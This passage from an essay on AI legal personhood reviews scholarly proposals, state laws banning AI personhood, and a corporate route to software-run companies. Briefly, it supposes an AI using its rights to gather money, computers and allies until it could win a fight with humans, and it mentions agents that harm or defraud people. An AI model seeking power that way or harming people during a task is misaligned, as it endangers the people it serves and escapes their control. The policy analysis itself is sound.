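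Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious or deserves anything, so it is easier to test than arguments about machine suffering. But it assumes a balance of power, because trade keeps the peace only while each side expects to gain more from it than from fighting. An AI that used its rights to acquire money, computers and allies might eventually expect to win a fight. Their proposal could then have postponed the conflict and made it harder for humans to survive.

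The proposal also has little to offer for today's AI agents. The prospect of losing property would not have led the gym software to spare the other customer, because the software had no interests beyond its task. Defenders of the proposal can accept this, because it concerns systems that do not yet clearly exist.

In "A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" (2025), Joel Leibo and co-authors suggest that societies should treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that they can assign in parts to solve particular problems, and stop asking whether an AI system really is a person. An AI might have the capacity to be sued, for instance, without any right to vote or to stay switched on.

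Treating an AI agent like a ship is most appealing when the agent has no identifiable owner. Suppose someone sets up a trading agent that pays for its own servers with cryptocurrency, then dies or disappears, and the agent later defrauds somebody. Under this rule, a court could seize the agent's funds and compensate the victim without first finding out who made it. If lawmakers granted only this part of legal personhood, they could leave the maker's own liability unchanged, which would avoid most of the objection that personhood shields makers.

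A court may be able to use an AI agent's funds to compensate people it has harmed without calling the agent a person. American courts already hear forfeiture cases in which the government proceeds against property directly, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006), and these cases do not make the property a legal person. A victim needs a rule that makes the agent's funds available and a way to take control of the wallet that holds them. Taking control of the wallet is mainly a technical problem, which no legal status would solve.

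### States that forbid it

Some American legislatures have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 against granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. North Dakota excluded much the same list from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law prevents the state's courts and other government bodies from recognising legal personhood in such things. These laws group AI with animals and natural features, which suggests that their sponsors were thinking about rivers and animals at least as much as about software.

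Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying. It would also make people and companies, such as the systems' owners, users and developers, responsible for harm the systems cause.

The best argument for banning AI personhood is that it would prevent anyone from using personhood to avoid liability. California's Senate committee quoted a similar warning by the law professor Michael Duffy when it considered AB 316. But a ban does not in itself make developers liable, and AB 316 prevents them from using an AI's autonomy as a defense without banning personhood. A broad ban could also stop courts from using a limited form of personhood to help victims, as maritime courts do with ships. The Ohio bill would also declare that AI is not sentient, which adds nothing to the liability rule and would put an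 error in the law if it turned out to be false.

These bans may also be easier to avoid than their wording suggests. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American statutes would let a person set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement requiring it to do whatever a program's output directs, and then resign as its only member. Software would then run a company that is itself a legal person. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, partly because many statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. If it did work, a law against AI personhood would not clearly prevent it, because nobody would have asked the state to recognise the program as a person. A legislature that wanted to stop it would have to require every company to keep a human in charge.
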